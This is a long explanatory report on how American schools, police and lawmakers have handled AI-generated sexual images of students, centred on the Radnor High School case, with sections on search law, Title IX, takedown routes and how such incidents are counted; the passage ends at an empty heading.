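A district can usually view bus video without a warrant or anyone's permission. In Lafourche, the video showed students circulating images, though a camera over the seats rarely captures a screen clearly enough to identify the person in a picture. A school that regards the matter as a rumour may not think to save the video in time.

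### What American school staff may search, keep and copy

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, applies to public schools. The Supreme Court set a looser standard for them in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), a case about a search of a girl's purse for cigarettes. School officials do not need a warrant, but they must have reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will turn up evidence that someone broke the law or a school rule. The search must also stay within what that suspicion justifies and must not be excessively intrusive, given the student's age and sex and the nature of the offence. This rule does not bind private schools, which depend mostly on their contracts with families.

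The Court has not ruled on how this standard applies to students' phones. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of a person they have arrested, because a phone can hold most of someone's private life. Lower courts have usually kept the looser standard for schools, but they disagree about what searches it allows.

School staff in Nazareth, Pennsylvania, confiscated a student's phone because he had it out against the rules, then used it to call other students and read his messages. In 2006 a federal court held that taking the phone was justified but that the student could sue over the search, since nobody had suspected him of anything beyond having the phone out. In 2010 a federal court in Mississippi upheld a search of a boy's photos after staff caught him using his phone against the rules. California's electronic privacy law goes further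 than the Constitution requires, and is generally understood to require a warrant, consent or an emergency before staff at a public school search a student's phone.

By the afternoon, the principal at Sixth Ward probably had reasonable grounds to search the boy's phone for the images. Girls had named him and given specific accounts, and more girls had come forward. A court might still have found second-hand accounts too weak. The principal would also have had to search only the places on the phone where such pictures might be, and reading all the boy's messages from the summer would have been hard to justify.

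But using that authority to look through the phone would have made a member of staff view fake nudes of children at the school, and a student can block the search by refusing to unlock the phone. The safer course, much as in England, is for staff to confiscate the phone, note who took it and when, and hand it to police, who can ask a judge for a warrant. Police with good reason to expect evidence on a phone can usually hold it briefly while they apply for one. A deputy was in the building, so all of this could have happened before the school day ended. Courts have differed on whether a deputy working in a school may search under the school's looser standard, which is another reason to get a warrant.

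Staff who copy an image risk breaking federal law, which bans possessing sexually explicit images of real children, including fakes. Someone with fewer than three such images has a defence only if they act promptly and in good faith, let nobody except law enforcement see the images, and either destroy them or report them and give police access. An assistant principal who emails a picture to the principal, or saves it in the discipline file, could lose that defence. Pennsylvania's own law makes an exception for genuine educational, governmental or judicial purposes, but the federal defence is much narrower.

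School staff can be prosecuted for keeping sexual images of students, although this is rare. In Virginia in 2008, an assistant principal investigating students' sexting kept a copy of a picture on the principal's instructions. Prosecutors charged him with possessing child pornography, and a judge dismissed the case the following year.

Staff may still record usernames, group chat names, what each witness described, when students saw an image, and who else was there. They may also photograph the text of a conversation if no sexual image is visible.

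## December 2025 to 2026: Radnor, off-campus conduct and the treatment of victims

Police eventually recovered the images in the Council Rock and Lafourche Parish cases, but they never did in the case at Radnor High School, a public school in the Philadelphia suburbs. The girls there have not seen the videos that other students described to them, and the boy accused of making the videos has reportedly admitted to something much milder. Parents say the district treated the matter as rumour and as off-campus conduct.

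### Five girls and no video

In early December 2025, boys told five ninth-grade girls, aged 14 and 15, that a male classmate had used AI to make sexual videos of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer dates this to 2 December, but *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*, a 404 Media investigation (Cole, 2026), puts it on the night of 3 December. One mother remembers a boy writing on Snapchat, "Nobody tell their parents." When her daughter walked into school the next morning, everyone was staring at her.

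Cole quotes messages in which the accused boy told friends that his parents had taken his phone and knew he had spent money, but didn't know on what. He had paid $250 for a subscription to an app in Apple's App Store. He said he was sending the messages from a school-issued device. He stayed away from school the next day, and one of the girls texted her mother that his friends were "now saying that they didn't see anything, but they did". Parents also told Cole that boys had been showing the images at school lunch tables for weeks.

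That morning the parents emailed the school to ask for an investigation, discipline, support for their daughters and an effort to stop the videos spreading. School officials said two reports also reached the Safe2Say tip line (O'Halloran, 2026, *Mom, they think I'm lying*). The district says it contacted the police and child welfare authorities on the day it spoke to the families. That was much faster than Council Rock, and Pennsylvania law did not yet clearly require it.

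The parents complain mainly about how staff questioned the girls that day. They had asked the school to contact them first, and two parents told O'Halloran that it did not. One of them said that staff visibly escorted girls from class to the principal's office when the whole school already knew, and that a 45-year-old man interviewed them one at a time. One girl called home in tears and said, "Mom, they think I'm lying." Another mother told the Inquirer that the principal described it as the boys' word against her daughter's and said he was "so glad nothing was shared" on social media, which nobody could have known so early. The district's spokesperson replied in general terms that the district handles student matters with care and sensitivity.

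The girls had not seen the videos, so they could not have told an interviewer much. They did have messages from the boys, which staff could have asked for with a parent in the room. The boys were the key witnesses, and their stories were already changing.

*New details about reported AI-generated video of Radnor High School students* (O'Halloran, 2025) reports that a week later the police chief, Chris Flanagan, said his officers had no copy of the video and spoke of "the rumor mill exploding vs. reality". Police later told the parents that the boy acknowledged making videos of the girls dancing in bikinis, that he no longer had the app and that his phone held no videos. The parents did not believe this was all. One mother doubted that a 14-year-old boy would have reported a clip of girls in bikinis, and her daughter had heard of something far more explicit.

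According to the parents, police also said they had not subpoenaed the app or any social media company. In Council Rock, Snapchat's data had led officers to a second suspect. Here the app's operator might have kept the videos, and a $250 subscription should have left a payment record. The district owned the school-issued device and could have secured it on the first morning, though it isn't clear whether staff knew the boy had used it. Flanagan and the district attorney's office declined to comment to the Inquirer, so police may have had undisclosed reasons for stopping.

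Prosecutors charged the boy with harassment. They did not have the video, and he admitted only that it showed dancing in bikinis, so they would have struggled to prove an offence involving AI CSAM.

### What the district told families

In a message to all parents on Monday 8 December, the principal, Joseph MacNamara, addressed "concerns and rumors" about a video reported to show several students "in an inappropriate manner" (Worthington, 2025, *Radnor High School alerts families to 'inappropriate' AI video depicting students*). He said the school had notified the police, was treating the matter urgently and had contacted the affected families.

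On 16 January 2026, the district announced that the police investigation was over. The message, which Flanagan also signed, said that a student had taken publicly available photos of classmates outside school hours and used an app that made them "appear to move and dance". It added that "no evidence shared with law enforcement depicted anything inappropriate or any other related crime".

A week later, on 23 January, the police announced the harassment charge on Facebook. They said they had investigated the possible use of AI to make "non-consensual sexualized imagery of numerous juveniles". The parents say the charge dated from two days before the district's message, according to Fox 29's *Radnor school board faces criticism over response to AI student videos*.

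When the Inquirer asked why the message had left out the charge, the district's spokesperson said police had helped write it and Flanagan had signed it. She also said the district was limited in what it could share about minors. Flanagan declined to comment on the discrepancy.

The sentence about evidence may have been literally true, since nobody had given the police a video, but most parents would have taken it to mean that nothing sexual had happened. Privacy is a good reason to leave out the boy's name and punishment, but not the charge, which the police announced without identifying anyone.

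The December email is easier to defend, because the school had no proof yet and treating the allegation as fact would have been unfair to the boy. But the word "report" would have been as cautious as "rumor" without suggesting that the girls had made something up. One mother told the Inquirer that her daughter "just felt like no one believed her". Audrey Greenberg, the mother of another girl, later told a board committee how painful it had been to get emails calling the event "rumors and speculation".

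### When a public school may punish off-campus conduct

One Radnor mother told the Inquirer, "They kept saying, 'This is off campus.'" The district had a legal reason to be careful. Public schools are part of the government, so the First Amendment limits how they can punish students for speech, and courts generally treat pictures and videos as speech.

The basic test, which lawyers call the substantial-disruption test, comes from *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), a case about students who wore black armbands to school to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held that a school may restrict student expression that materially disrupts classwork, causes substantial disorder or invades the rights of others. A school may also act before a disruption happens if it can reasonably predict one.

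The Court applied the test to off-campus speech in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), another Pennsylvania case. A 14-year-old girl who had failed to make the varsity cheerleading squad posted a vulgar complaint on Snapchat from a shop on a Saturday. Her school suspended her from the junior squad for a year. The Court ruled for her by eight votes to one and gave three reasons for caution about off-campus speech:

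- Parents, rather than the school, are normally responsible for a child outside school.
- If a school could regulate speech both on and off campus, a student might have nowhere to say a particular thing.
- Schools have an interest in protecting unpopular opinions.

But the justices declined to rule that schools can never regulate off-campus speech. Their examples of conduct that a school might still regulate included serious bullying or harassment aimed at particular individuals.

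A sexual video of a named classmate fits that example closely. It expresses no unpopular opinion, and a boy banned from making it can still say anything he likes about the girl, the school or AI. If the video shows a child in sexually explicit conduct, he probably has no free speech defence, because the Court has long excluded real child sexual abuse material from protection and lower courts have mostly extended this to altered pictures of identifiable children. The video that the Radnor boy reportedly admitted to is a harder case, because a clip of a girl dancing in a bikini may count as protected expression. A school that can prove nothing worse needs to show disruption or an invasion of her rights.

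Radnor had evidence of disruption. Greenberg told Cole that her daughter had been calling for weeks asking to come home early and could not concentrate. The school offered the girls ways to avoid the boys during the day, which makes it difficult to argue that the videos had no effect there. In 2022, a federal appeals court in California upheld discipline in a comparable case, in which students had run a private Instagram account off campus that mocked Black classmates. That ruling does not bind courts in Pennsylvania, but it is an example of how a court can apply *Mahanoy* to targeted harassment.

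Pennsylvania's bullying law covers acts in a school setting, but it lets districts include serious acts elsewhere in their own definitions of bullying. A district that has not done so has a weaker basis for disciplining students for those acts, and a suspended student's family could challenge the suspension on that ground.

These limits apply to punishment, so they do not stop a school from interviewing witnesses, checking its own devices, supervising a lunch room or moving a boy to a different class. The district could have done all of this while its lawyers were deciding whether it could suspend him.

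### What Title IX requires

The Radnor parents also say the district should have opened a Title IX investigation. A 2024 version of the Title IX rules explicitly covered intimate images "altered or generated by AI" and off-campus behaviour that affected students at school, according to Student Privacy Compass' *New Title IX Rule Defines Deepfakes as Sexual Harassment*. A federal court struck that version down in January 2025, before the Radnor case, and the Department of Education went back to enforcing its 2020 rules. Education Law Center-PA's *Students' Rights & K-12 Schools' Obligations Under Title IX* (2026), a guide from a non-profit that represents students, explains how the 2020 rules apply in Pennsylvania schools.

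As in Lafourche, a school has actual knowledge of alleged harassment, and must respond, once any employee learns of it. At Radnor, that happened no later than the morning of the parents' email. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recipient's response to sexual harassment* (2021), the response must be prompt and not "clearly unreasonable in light of the known circumstances".

Each district must have a Title IX coordinator, who contacts the student, asks what she wants and explains the help available, known as supportive measures. The school must offer this help for free, whether or not she files a complaint.

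The school has to start a formal investigation only when a student, a parent or the coordinator files a formal written complaint asking for one. The coordinator may file even against the student's wishes. The school must then presume that the accused is not responsible, let both sides see the evidence, and appoint a decision-maker who is neither the investigator nor the coordinator. The process typically takes months. The rules generally bar the school from disciplining the accused for the harassment until it is finished, although the school can remove a student who poses an immediate physical threat.

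To fall under Title IX, the harassment must have happened in the school's "education program or activity", meaning on school grounds or in circumstances where the school had substantial control over both the accused and the setting. It must also be so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it effectively denies the student equal access to education. If a complaint fails either test, the school must dismiss it under Title IX, though it can still apply its own rules.

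The parents say the district told them they had to file complaints themselves. This was only partly right, because the coordinator could also have signed one. Their first email may have come close to being a formal complaint, since it was a written request for an investigation. The rules expect families to send complaints to the coordinator. This email went to the principal and a counsellor, but either could have forwarded it.

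The publicly established facts don't settle whether the complaint would have met the location test. The parents allege that boys showed the videos at lunch tables. If they did, the harassment took place on school grounds and the "off campus" answer fails. Education Law Center-PA also counts incidents that involve school-sponsored devices, but Cole's account shows only that the boy used one to talk about the app, not that he made or sent videos with it. National Women's Law Center (2023) gives another example of substantial control, in which a student harasses somebody online from a personal device during a school-sponsored activity. The district could reasonably have doubted some of this, but a formal investigation is how a school would find out, so the doubt was a poor reason not to start one.

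A Title IX complaint in Hingham, Massachusetts, failed on this point. A mother filed it in January after another student made a fake sexual image of her daughter. About four and a half months later, the district wrote that the conduct was "inappropriate and hurtful" but that there was "insufficient evidence to conclude it occurred in the District's schools", according to Boston 25 News' *Hingham family files Title IX complaint after student creates deepfake image*. The mother says students shared the picture in the hallways, but by then witnesses could have forgotten whose phone they saw and where. She also learned that the middle school would not discipline the student who had made the image.

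Both legal groups advise schools not to let a case end there. The National Women's Law Center wants schools to have a separate policy requiring them to address every report of sexual harassment, wherever the harassment happened. Education Law Center-PA tells families whose Title IX complaint has been dismissed to ask for an ordinary bullying or harassment investigation and a safety plan.

### Quiet rooms and early exits

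Parents say Radnor told the girls they could go to a quiet room or leave classes early to avoid the boys if they were uncomfortable. Parents in Council Rock described the same offer. Cole adds that Radnor's girls could eat lunch alone. The district says it also provided continuing access to a counsellor and a social worker.

Some girls may want a quiet room, and a school can easily offer one. But each of these arrangements except the counselling changes the girl's day but not the boy's. If she leaves six classes a day five minutes early, she misses two and a half hours of teaching a week. Eating alone cuts her off from her friends when other students are talking about her.

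The Title IX rules allow schools to divide the burden more evenly between the two students. Before a finding, supportive measures may burden the accused a little, but they may not burden him unreasonably or punish him. Education Law Center-PA's examples include changing his seat or class, forbidding him to contact the complainant and supervising the places where they are likely to meet. The complainant could get extra time for assignments, a chance to retake an exam and an escort between lessons. The school could have started most of these measures in the first week without deciding who was telling the truth.

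The girls also had to share the corridors with the boys who had reportedly watched the videos, and a no-contact rule for one boy would not have covered his friends. Extra staff in the lunch room and corridors would have helped, as would a warning that retaliation also breaks school rules.

Morgan Dorfman, the mother of another of the girls, told a meeting with Governor Josh Shapiro in March 2026 that parents mostly needed a road map. "Who do you call? When do you call them?" she asked, according to WHYY's *Real world consequences*. She also asked whether parents should save the phone or delete everything. She said that in hindsight they should have gone straight to the police. Greenberg told the same meeting that "we were revictimized by the response by the school".

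Bernard and Hanna report in *Their kids were victimized by AI deepfakes* that Shapiro told reporters afterwards that there was a hole in the state's approach and that he would ask the Pennsylvania Department of Education to address it immediately. A state protocol would help because most schools will see very few cases, and each would otherwise have to invent its own response. In the meantime, a district could give families a one-page sheet with the names of the Title IX coordinator and the police contact, the supportive measures available, and the steps for getting an image removed.

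### Getting an image taken down

The answer to Dorfman's question about deleting is to ask the police first, because the images and messages are evidence. After that, the two main ways to get a picture off the internet in the United States have almost the same name but work quite differently.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's Take It Down service identifies pictures by their hashes, which are strings of characters that software calculates from a file. A student selects the picture on her own phone or computer, and the software calculates the hash there, so the picture never leaves her device. The center adds the hash to a list, and participating platforms compare it with the hashes of files on their services. When one matches, the platform can remove the file and block new uploads. Some hashes change completely if anyone alters the file, while others still match after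 resizing or light editing. Neither kind will usually match a heavily cropped or newly generated picture.

The Take It Down Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

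| | Take It Down service | Request under the Take It Down Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | People depicted while under 18 | Anyone depicted, or somebody they authorise |
| What it requires | The image file | Enough detail to find the image, a signature, contact details and a statement that the depicted person did not consent |
| Anonymous | Yes | No |
| Where it works | Platforms that have agreed to take part | Public platforms built mainly around what users post |
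| Deadline | None | 48 hours |

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the 48-hour rule. Families can complain to it, but the Act does not let them sue the platform. Free speech groups object that companies will remove lawful posts, since the Act penalises slow removal and protects companies that remove too much in good faith. That criticism has some force for adults and for news, but little for a fake nude of a 14-year-old, which hardly anyone would argue for keeping up.

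Neither route would have helped the girls at Radnor much. They had never seen the videos, so they had no file to hash and no link to send. If the videos showed only what the boy reportedly admitted, the Act would not have covered them, since its definition requires nudity or sexual conduct. The 48-hour duty, like the Take It Down service, may not cover private chats.

This gives police another reason to try to recover files that a suspect has deleted. Officers can pass a recovered picture to the center, which shares hashes of known abuse images with platforms. The girl then has some protection against copies she doesn't know about, without having to look at them.

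### Radnor's new rules, clause by clause

About 30 parents attended the school board's policy committee meeting on 10 February 2026. They wanted firm timelines for investigations, parental consent before interviews and yearly lessons on AI, according to *Radnor High School parents want policy changes after AI deepfake scandal* (Pinder, 2026). Jannie Lau, who chairs the committee, conceded that the district's existing AI rules covered only the use of district-issued devices. The full board approved changes in April, and administrators presented the detailed regulations in May.

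The April policy prohibits students from using generative AI without consent "to create, modify, distribute, or solicit sexualized, indecent, or intimate content involving another person", according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned 'nonconsensual use of generative AI'*. It also classes such use as sexual harassment. The wording is usefully broad. "Create" covers a student who shows the picture to nobody, "solicit" covers one who asks a friend to make it, and "another person" covers teachers. "Sexualized" probably covers dancing in a bikini, so the district could now discipline a student who made the same admission as the Radnor boy. But the policy cannot widen the federal definition of harassment, so a Title IX complaint would still have to meet the federal tests.

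Under the new bullying policy, a later regulation was to give examples of when the district has authority over what students do off campus. Under the revised harassment policy, the district must investigate conduct "in the district's education program or activity", the same phrase that limits Title IX. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Greenberg objected to the vagueness because the girls felt the effects at school every day. Dorfman told the board that its response had taught students "that if something is deleted, it never happened".

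The May regulations state that the district has authority over off-campus behaviour that "materially and substantially disrupts the operations of the school", which is close to the *Tinker* wording. Lau said it would be "extremely rare" for online harassment of this kind not to meet that standard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district is looking to enlist outside experts*. Greenberg still found it too vague, because the harm can be missed days, lost friendships and poor mental health. Her concern is reasonable, since an administrator could see five girls quietly skipping lunch and conclude that the school was operating normally. The regulations could have addressed this by stating that a sexual fake of a fellow student meets the standard.

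The regulations also prohibit "demeaning" AI content, a term that does not appear in the April ban. It could cover a humiliating clip that is not sexual, or a mocking cartoon of a classmate made at home on a Saturday. *Mahanoy* is a serious obstacle to punishing a student for the cartoon, so the district would be wise to apply this part of the rule off campus only when it can show real disruption.

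**Interviews.** Staff must now consider who should be present when they question a student, given the student's age, sex and background and the subject of the investigation. This responds to the complaint about girls being alone with a male administrator, but staff could consider the question and still leave a girl alone with one. The district also didn't require parental consent, which parents had asked for. Requiring it for every interview would be a mistake, because the parents of an accused boy could refuse or warn him in time to destroy evidence. That reason doesn't apply to girls who say they are victims, and the district could have promised to call their parents before interviewing them.

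**Victims and the chain of command.** After the April vote, Greenberg welcomed a passage noting that AI deepfakes may be criminal, but said the policies did not tell victims what support to expect. In May she asked for a rule that staff immediately notify the Title IX coordinator and central administrators of any report of AI-generated sexual content. This was probably the most useful proposal anyone made, because it would cost nothing and would have brought the December case to the one employee whose job includes offering supportive measures. Reporting to the authorities is less of a gap, since House Bill 2474's reporting duty will apply from late January 2027.

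The district said it would bring in outside professionals from the summer into the autumn to review its policies and practices. Susan Stern, another board member, wanted an expert "on hand" for the next incident, and Lau suggested hiring an outside law firm for future Title IX investigations. Lau said a district's usual lawyer might side with the district to protect the relationship: "you don't want to bite the hand that feeds you." The district would still be paying an outside firm, so hiring one would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

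Greenberg thought the rules would not prevent another poor response by administrators. Much of what hurt the girls in December, such as the walk to the office, the remark about the boys' word and the emails about rumours, came from how particular adults behaved, which policy can only partly control. The board also promised to update the student handbook and develop lessons for all students.

### Calabasas: suing the district

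Families who think a school failed their child can also sue. In 2025, a current or former student of Calabasas High School, near Los Angeles, and her family were suing the Las Virgenes Unified School District over events from nearly two years earlier. She says that another girl secretly filmed her in the shower and later used AI to put her face on nude bodies. Some of the pictures allegedly reached other students and a pornographic website. The family claims that the district failed to act properly despite reports of harassment and bullying over seven months, according to PetaPixel's *California School District Faces Lawsuit After Student Shares AI Nude Photos*. The district had not responded to a request for comment when the article appeared in July 2025.

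California has let victims sue the makers of sexual deepfakes since 2020, but PetaPixel reports that it is unclear whether anyone has won damages that way. One reason families turn to the school may be that a school district has a budget and usually insurance, while a teenager rarely has money.

Winning damages from a school under Title IX is hard. Under *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the family must show that an official with power to act actually knew of severe and pervasive harassment, in a setting the school controlled, and that the school responded in a clearly unreasonable way. This test is stricter than the Department of Education's rules, under which notice to any school employee is enough. If the Calabasas family can prove seven months of reports, those would be strong evidence of knowledge. Pictures on a pornographic website are outside the school's control,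 so the family's case would be stronger on what happened among students at school.

The Radnor families would probably struggle to meet the same standard. The district says it called the police and child welfare on the first day, and it interviewed students and offered counselling. A court could find that it treated the girls badly and still not call its response clearly unreasonable. The families' best argument would be the district's refusal to open a Title IX investigation, particularly if they could prove that boys had shown the videos at lunch. Education Law Center-PA says the deadline for such a suit in Pennsylvania is two years from the incident unless an exception applies, so they have until about December 2027 to sue.

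## 2026: how incidents are counted, and how reports could be designed

The Radnor case is well documented because unhappy parents talked to reporters. Lake Zurich High School, in a suburb northwest of Chicago, seems to have handled a similar report more smoothly in early 2026, and outsiders know much less about that case.

### What a prompt referral leaves on record

On 26 February 2026, administrators at Lake Zurich High School heard that students might have used AI to make pornographic images of other students, and they told the police the same day. Together with a detective, they contacted the families of the students depicted and of those suspected of making, keeping or sharing the images, according to the Daily Herald's *Alleged use of AI to generate pornographic images investigated at Lake Zurich*. The school collected information until 6 March and disciplined students based on what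 it knew by then. It gave its findings to the police, and no administrator looked at the images, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Lake Zurich High School investigates report of AI-generated explicit images of students* (2026).

This account comes from the district's own timeline, and the coverage includes no family's version of events. If the timeline is accurate, the school did on the first day what took Issaquah six days and, according to parents, took Council Rock five.

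The superintendent, Kelley Gallt, wrote to all families on 2 April, five weeks after the first report. The Chicago Tribune editorial *Teen bullying takes a dark, high-tech turn* said the conduct "only came to light April 2", which was true for the public, but the police and some families had known for weeks. Gallt said the district could not share the outcomes for the students involved. The police said only that the case involved several juveniles, and told CBS News for *Police investigate possible AI-generated pornographic images* that they would not comment further because of the students' ages. In July, *Illinois schools grapple with AI cyberbullying, deepfakes as new law takes effect* (Taxay, 2026) described the district's planned online safety lessons and mentioned no charges.

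Nobody has said publicly how many girls the images in the Lake Zurich case showed, what kind of tool the students used, whether police recovered any pictures or what help the girls received. There are good reasons to withhold each of these details, since the students are minors and the investigation was still open. But a principal in a neighboring district who receives a similar report can learn very little from the case beyond the fact that the school called the police.

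### Maps and databases built from the news

The broadest public list of cases is a map by Wired and Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. It links to 88 cases in 28 countries in which somebody used AI to "undress" girls and young women connected with schools, affecting more than 640 children. The map includes only cases that journalists have written about, so Lake Zurich could not have qualified before April. Including it would not have raised the total number of children, because nobody published how many were affected there.

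Indicator points out that many of the linked articles give no number of victims, so 640 is a minimum. Three of the 88 cases may account for about a fifth of that total. Investigators in Lancaster identified 60 people, the Bacchus Marsh images showed about 50 girls, and mothers in Almendralejo found pictures of more than 20, though the map may not use those figures.

An official count can be far larger. South Korea's education ministry recorded 833 victims in the nine months to late September 2024, more than the map shows for the whole world. The difference probably reflects the ministry's procedure for collecting reports more than how South Korean boys behave. The map's makers chose school cases to compare how schools and police responded, and it is useful for that, but a country may have many dots simply because it has many local newspapers.

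The AI Incident Database also depends on the press. Anyone can submit a news story, which an editor turns into a record. The record for Lake Zurich, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1574* (2026), dates from 7 July, more than four months after the school's first report, and is based on one article by the local news site Lake and McHenry County Scanner (2026). It gives no number of victims and identifies the AI system only as "synthetic media generation technology". The page also lists similar incidents, which software picks by comparing texts. For Lake Zurich it listed a Florida sheriff's predictive policing programme, a gunshot detector and a navigation app that had allegedly sent drivers into danger, but not the Issaquah case.

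The database preserves articles that a small news site might one day delete, but it also preserves the gaps in their reporting. One of the articles it stores on Issaquah, The New York Times' *Spurred by Teen Girls, States Move to Ban Deepfake Nudes* (2024), is mostly about state legislation and has almost nothing on what the school did. It also cites police documents that describe the victims in the Miami-Dade case as two girls aged 12 and 13, while other coverage included boys among the victims, so anyone counting from press reports has to choose between conflicting accounts.

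### Asking children directly

In February 2026, UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* reported that images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. That is nearly 2,000 times the map's figure.

The figure of 1.2 million children is an estimate from household surveys. In each country, interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or caregivers. The researchers multiplied the share of children who reported such an image by the number of children online in that country, which they calculated from UN population figures and estimated rates of internet use, and added up the results. The total is therefore based on at most a few hundred children's reports. In some countries the share was 1 in 25, or about 40 of the 1,000 children interviewed. Because of sampling error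 alone, the true share there could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 5 per cent. An error in a country with many teenagers changes the total much more than one in a small country.

A survey is still the best way to estimate how many children are affected, because it can reach children who have told nobody, though it misses those who don't know that a picture exists. It also doesn't show how many cases arise in schools, since the maker may have been a stranger or a relative. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) covers nine of the countries from the same round of research, including Brazil, Pakistan and Serbia, but not the United States. The highest national rates, about 4 per cent, are not far from the 6 per cent that Thorn found among American teenagers in 2024 and the 4 per cent it found in 2025.

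Indicator calls its map the tip of the iceberg and cites UNICEF's estimate. The map surely misses most cases, but comparing the two numbers does not show how many, because the map covers cases known to involve schools over several years, while UNICEF's estimate covers images made by anyone in a single year.

UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026), from the same project, found that children had told nobody about more than 40 per cent of cases, and that police, social workers and helplines heard about fewer than one case in a hundred. Children who told someone most often told a friend. The most common reason for not telling anyone was not knowing where to go or whom to tell, and UNICEF Innocenti adds that some of the children interviewed were afraid of losing their phones or accounts. These figures cover everything from unwanted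 sexual messages to blackmail, and adults may hear more often about a fake image that a whole class is sharing. Even so, a count based on police or helpline records probably includes only a small fraction of the children affected.

### Reports to the US national center

US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whose CyberTipline also accepts reports from the public. The center passes reports on to the police. These reports are the largest source of official data on the subject in the United States, but they are a poor guide to what happens in schools.

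The Stanford Cyber Policy Center found that mainstream platforms report the material they discover without systematically checking whether it was made with AI, which leaves that job to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and the police. This is probably partly because platforms have to report the image either way, so checking its origin takes a reviewer's time without changing the duty to report. Realistic fakes are also hard to tell from photographs, and a wrong label could send the police looking for the wrong kind of offence. In 2024 and early 2025, staff who handled such material told the researchers they believed there was little AI-made imagery on their platforms, but without systematic checks this is only an impression.

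Missing labels make the number of AI-related reports too low, but counting abuse images found in AI training data has made it much too high. The center received about 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Early in 2026 it told Bloomberg that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images while scanning data it had gathered to train AI models. These reports counted as AI-related even though the images may have been photographs taken years earlier, so the increase provides almost no information about students.

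Supporters of Pennsylvania's new reporting law cited 145,000 reports, a narrower group in which people used AI to alter abuse material or engage with it. These are closer to the problem schools face. But a platform's report describes an account and some files, and a 14-year-old's account may not show which school he attends. Platforms also have nothing to report when students share an image by passing a phone around.

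### Why nobody can say how many American schools have had a case

In July 2026, Banerji noted in *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* that there was no confirmed number of cases in Illinois or any other state. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn had put the number of affected schools first on her list of questions for further research.

No federal law requires schools to count fake sexual images. Some states count related incidents, but the data Illinois collects doesn't show how many involved such images. Since the 2024–25 school year, public districts and non-religious private schools there have had to send the state a yearly file of bullying incidents, without names. Under the Illinois State Board of Education's *Racism-Free Schools Law and Bullying Prevention Data Collection Guidance* (2024), each incident gets one row with the number of victims and offenders,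 and the school can mark it as sexual harassment, cyberbullying or both. The state's binding rule, the Illinois Administrative Code's *Bullying Prevention Policy and Data*, also requires schools to report what action they took, whether they told parents within 24 hours and how many safety plans they issued. Parents may ask the state for the number of incidents at their child's school.

The Lake Zurich incident belonged in the file due on 15 August 2026. But the guidance lists no category for AI, so fake nude images of several girls would look much the same in the state's data as a cruel group chat.

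Schools may also count different incidents because the guidance and the rule define a "verified" allegation differently. Under the guidance, it is one that would meet the definition of bullying if investigated, and schools must record it whatever the investigation finds. Under the rule, it is one that the school has determined to be bullying. A principal who follows the rule may therefore leave out an allegation against a boy who denies everything, even though the guidance requires schools to record it.

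From the 2026–27 school year, Illinois's definition of cyberbullying includes posting or distributing an "unauthorized digital replica" of someone, according to the Illinois General Assembly. This should bring more cases into cyberbullying records without making them easier to find there. The definition doesn't cover a student who makes a picture and shows it to nobody. Schools are adapting to the law differently. Banerji reports that one Illinois principal had added "deepfakes" and "likeness" to his school's policy, while another had left hers unchanged because she thought "cyberbullying" already covered them. The state board had to publish AI guidance by 1 July and was still writing it when Taxay asked.

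Other counts are narrower. Illinois also collects incidents of violence, but only those that took place on school grounds or during school activities and led to a suspension, expulsion or transfer to an alternative setting, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. A fake made at home and dealt with through counselling would meet neither condition. New Jersey, where the Westfield case took place, publishes yearly figures on disciplinary infractions and their consequences by school and district, according to the New Jersey Department of Education. These figures are a good record of what schools punished, but they may leave out cases in which a school could not prove who made a picture.

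Confidentiality hides much of the rest. Student privacy law keeps discipline files private, and a judge may expunge the Lancaster boys' cases after two years. Families who settle with a school may agree not to discuss the case, and nobody publishes a count of these agreements. Pfefferkorn's interviews could not establish whether schools were keeping many cases to themselves or few schools knew of any. A state could find out by adding a column for these cases to a form schools already fill in.

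### Three jobs for one report

People often want better reporting for different reasons, such as protecting a child now, holding somebody to account or helping others learn. Each purpose needs different information at a different speed.

A report meant to protect a student must provide a name and a place within the hour. The person who receives it must be able to act that day, for example by calling the girl's mother or moving a boy off her bus, even if the story has not yet been proven.

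To hold someone to account, an investigator needs evidence, the names of the accused and the witnesses, and a process that lets the accused respond. This takes months. The information has to stay confidential, but it cannot be anonymous, because a court has to know who a boy is before it can put him on probation.

Reports meant to help schools learn from incidents don't need to name anyone. They need to collect the same few facts from many schools, including those that handled incidents well, and they can wait until the end of the year.

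A reporting channel built for one of these jobs usually does the others badly. The 2023 tip about Lancaster Country Day School went to a service meant to protect students, but it protected nobody because neither the state office nor the school made sure that the other would act. Pennsylvania's House Bill 2474 should prevent a repeat by sending such reports to the child abuse hotline and the police. But as Lake Zurich showed, a case can reach the police on the first day without other schools learning anything from it. The Illinois file counts incidents but comes too late to protect the students involved, since a girl whose picture circulates in September appears in it only as part of a total the following August.

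Encode, an American advocacy group, runs a map of US cases with a form on which victims can anonymously record basic facts about where they are and who they are. *Digital Exploitation* (He and Billen, 2025) explains that many victims are afraid to come forward, and that the form lets them add cases the press has missed. It may well find girls whom no school has counted. But because the reports are anonymous, nobody can check that a case is real or tell whether several classmates have reported the same picture. Nobody can call a girl back either, so the form should give her the phone number of someone who can help before it asks her anything.

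An assistant principal will write as little as possible in the box marked "What went wrong?" if they know that the police, the state and perhaps a family's lawyer will all read the same form. This is a drawback of using one form for every purpose, even though it seems efficient.

### What aviation and hospitals do

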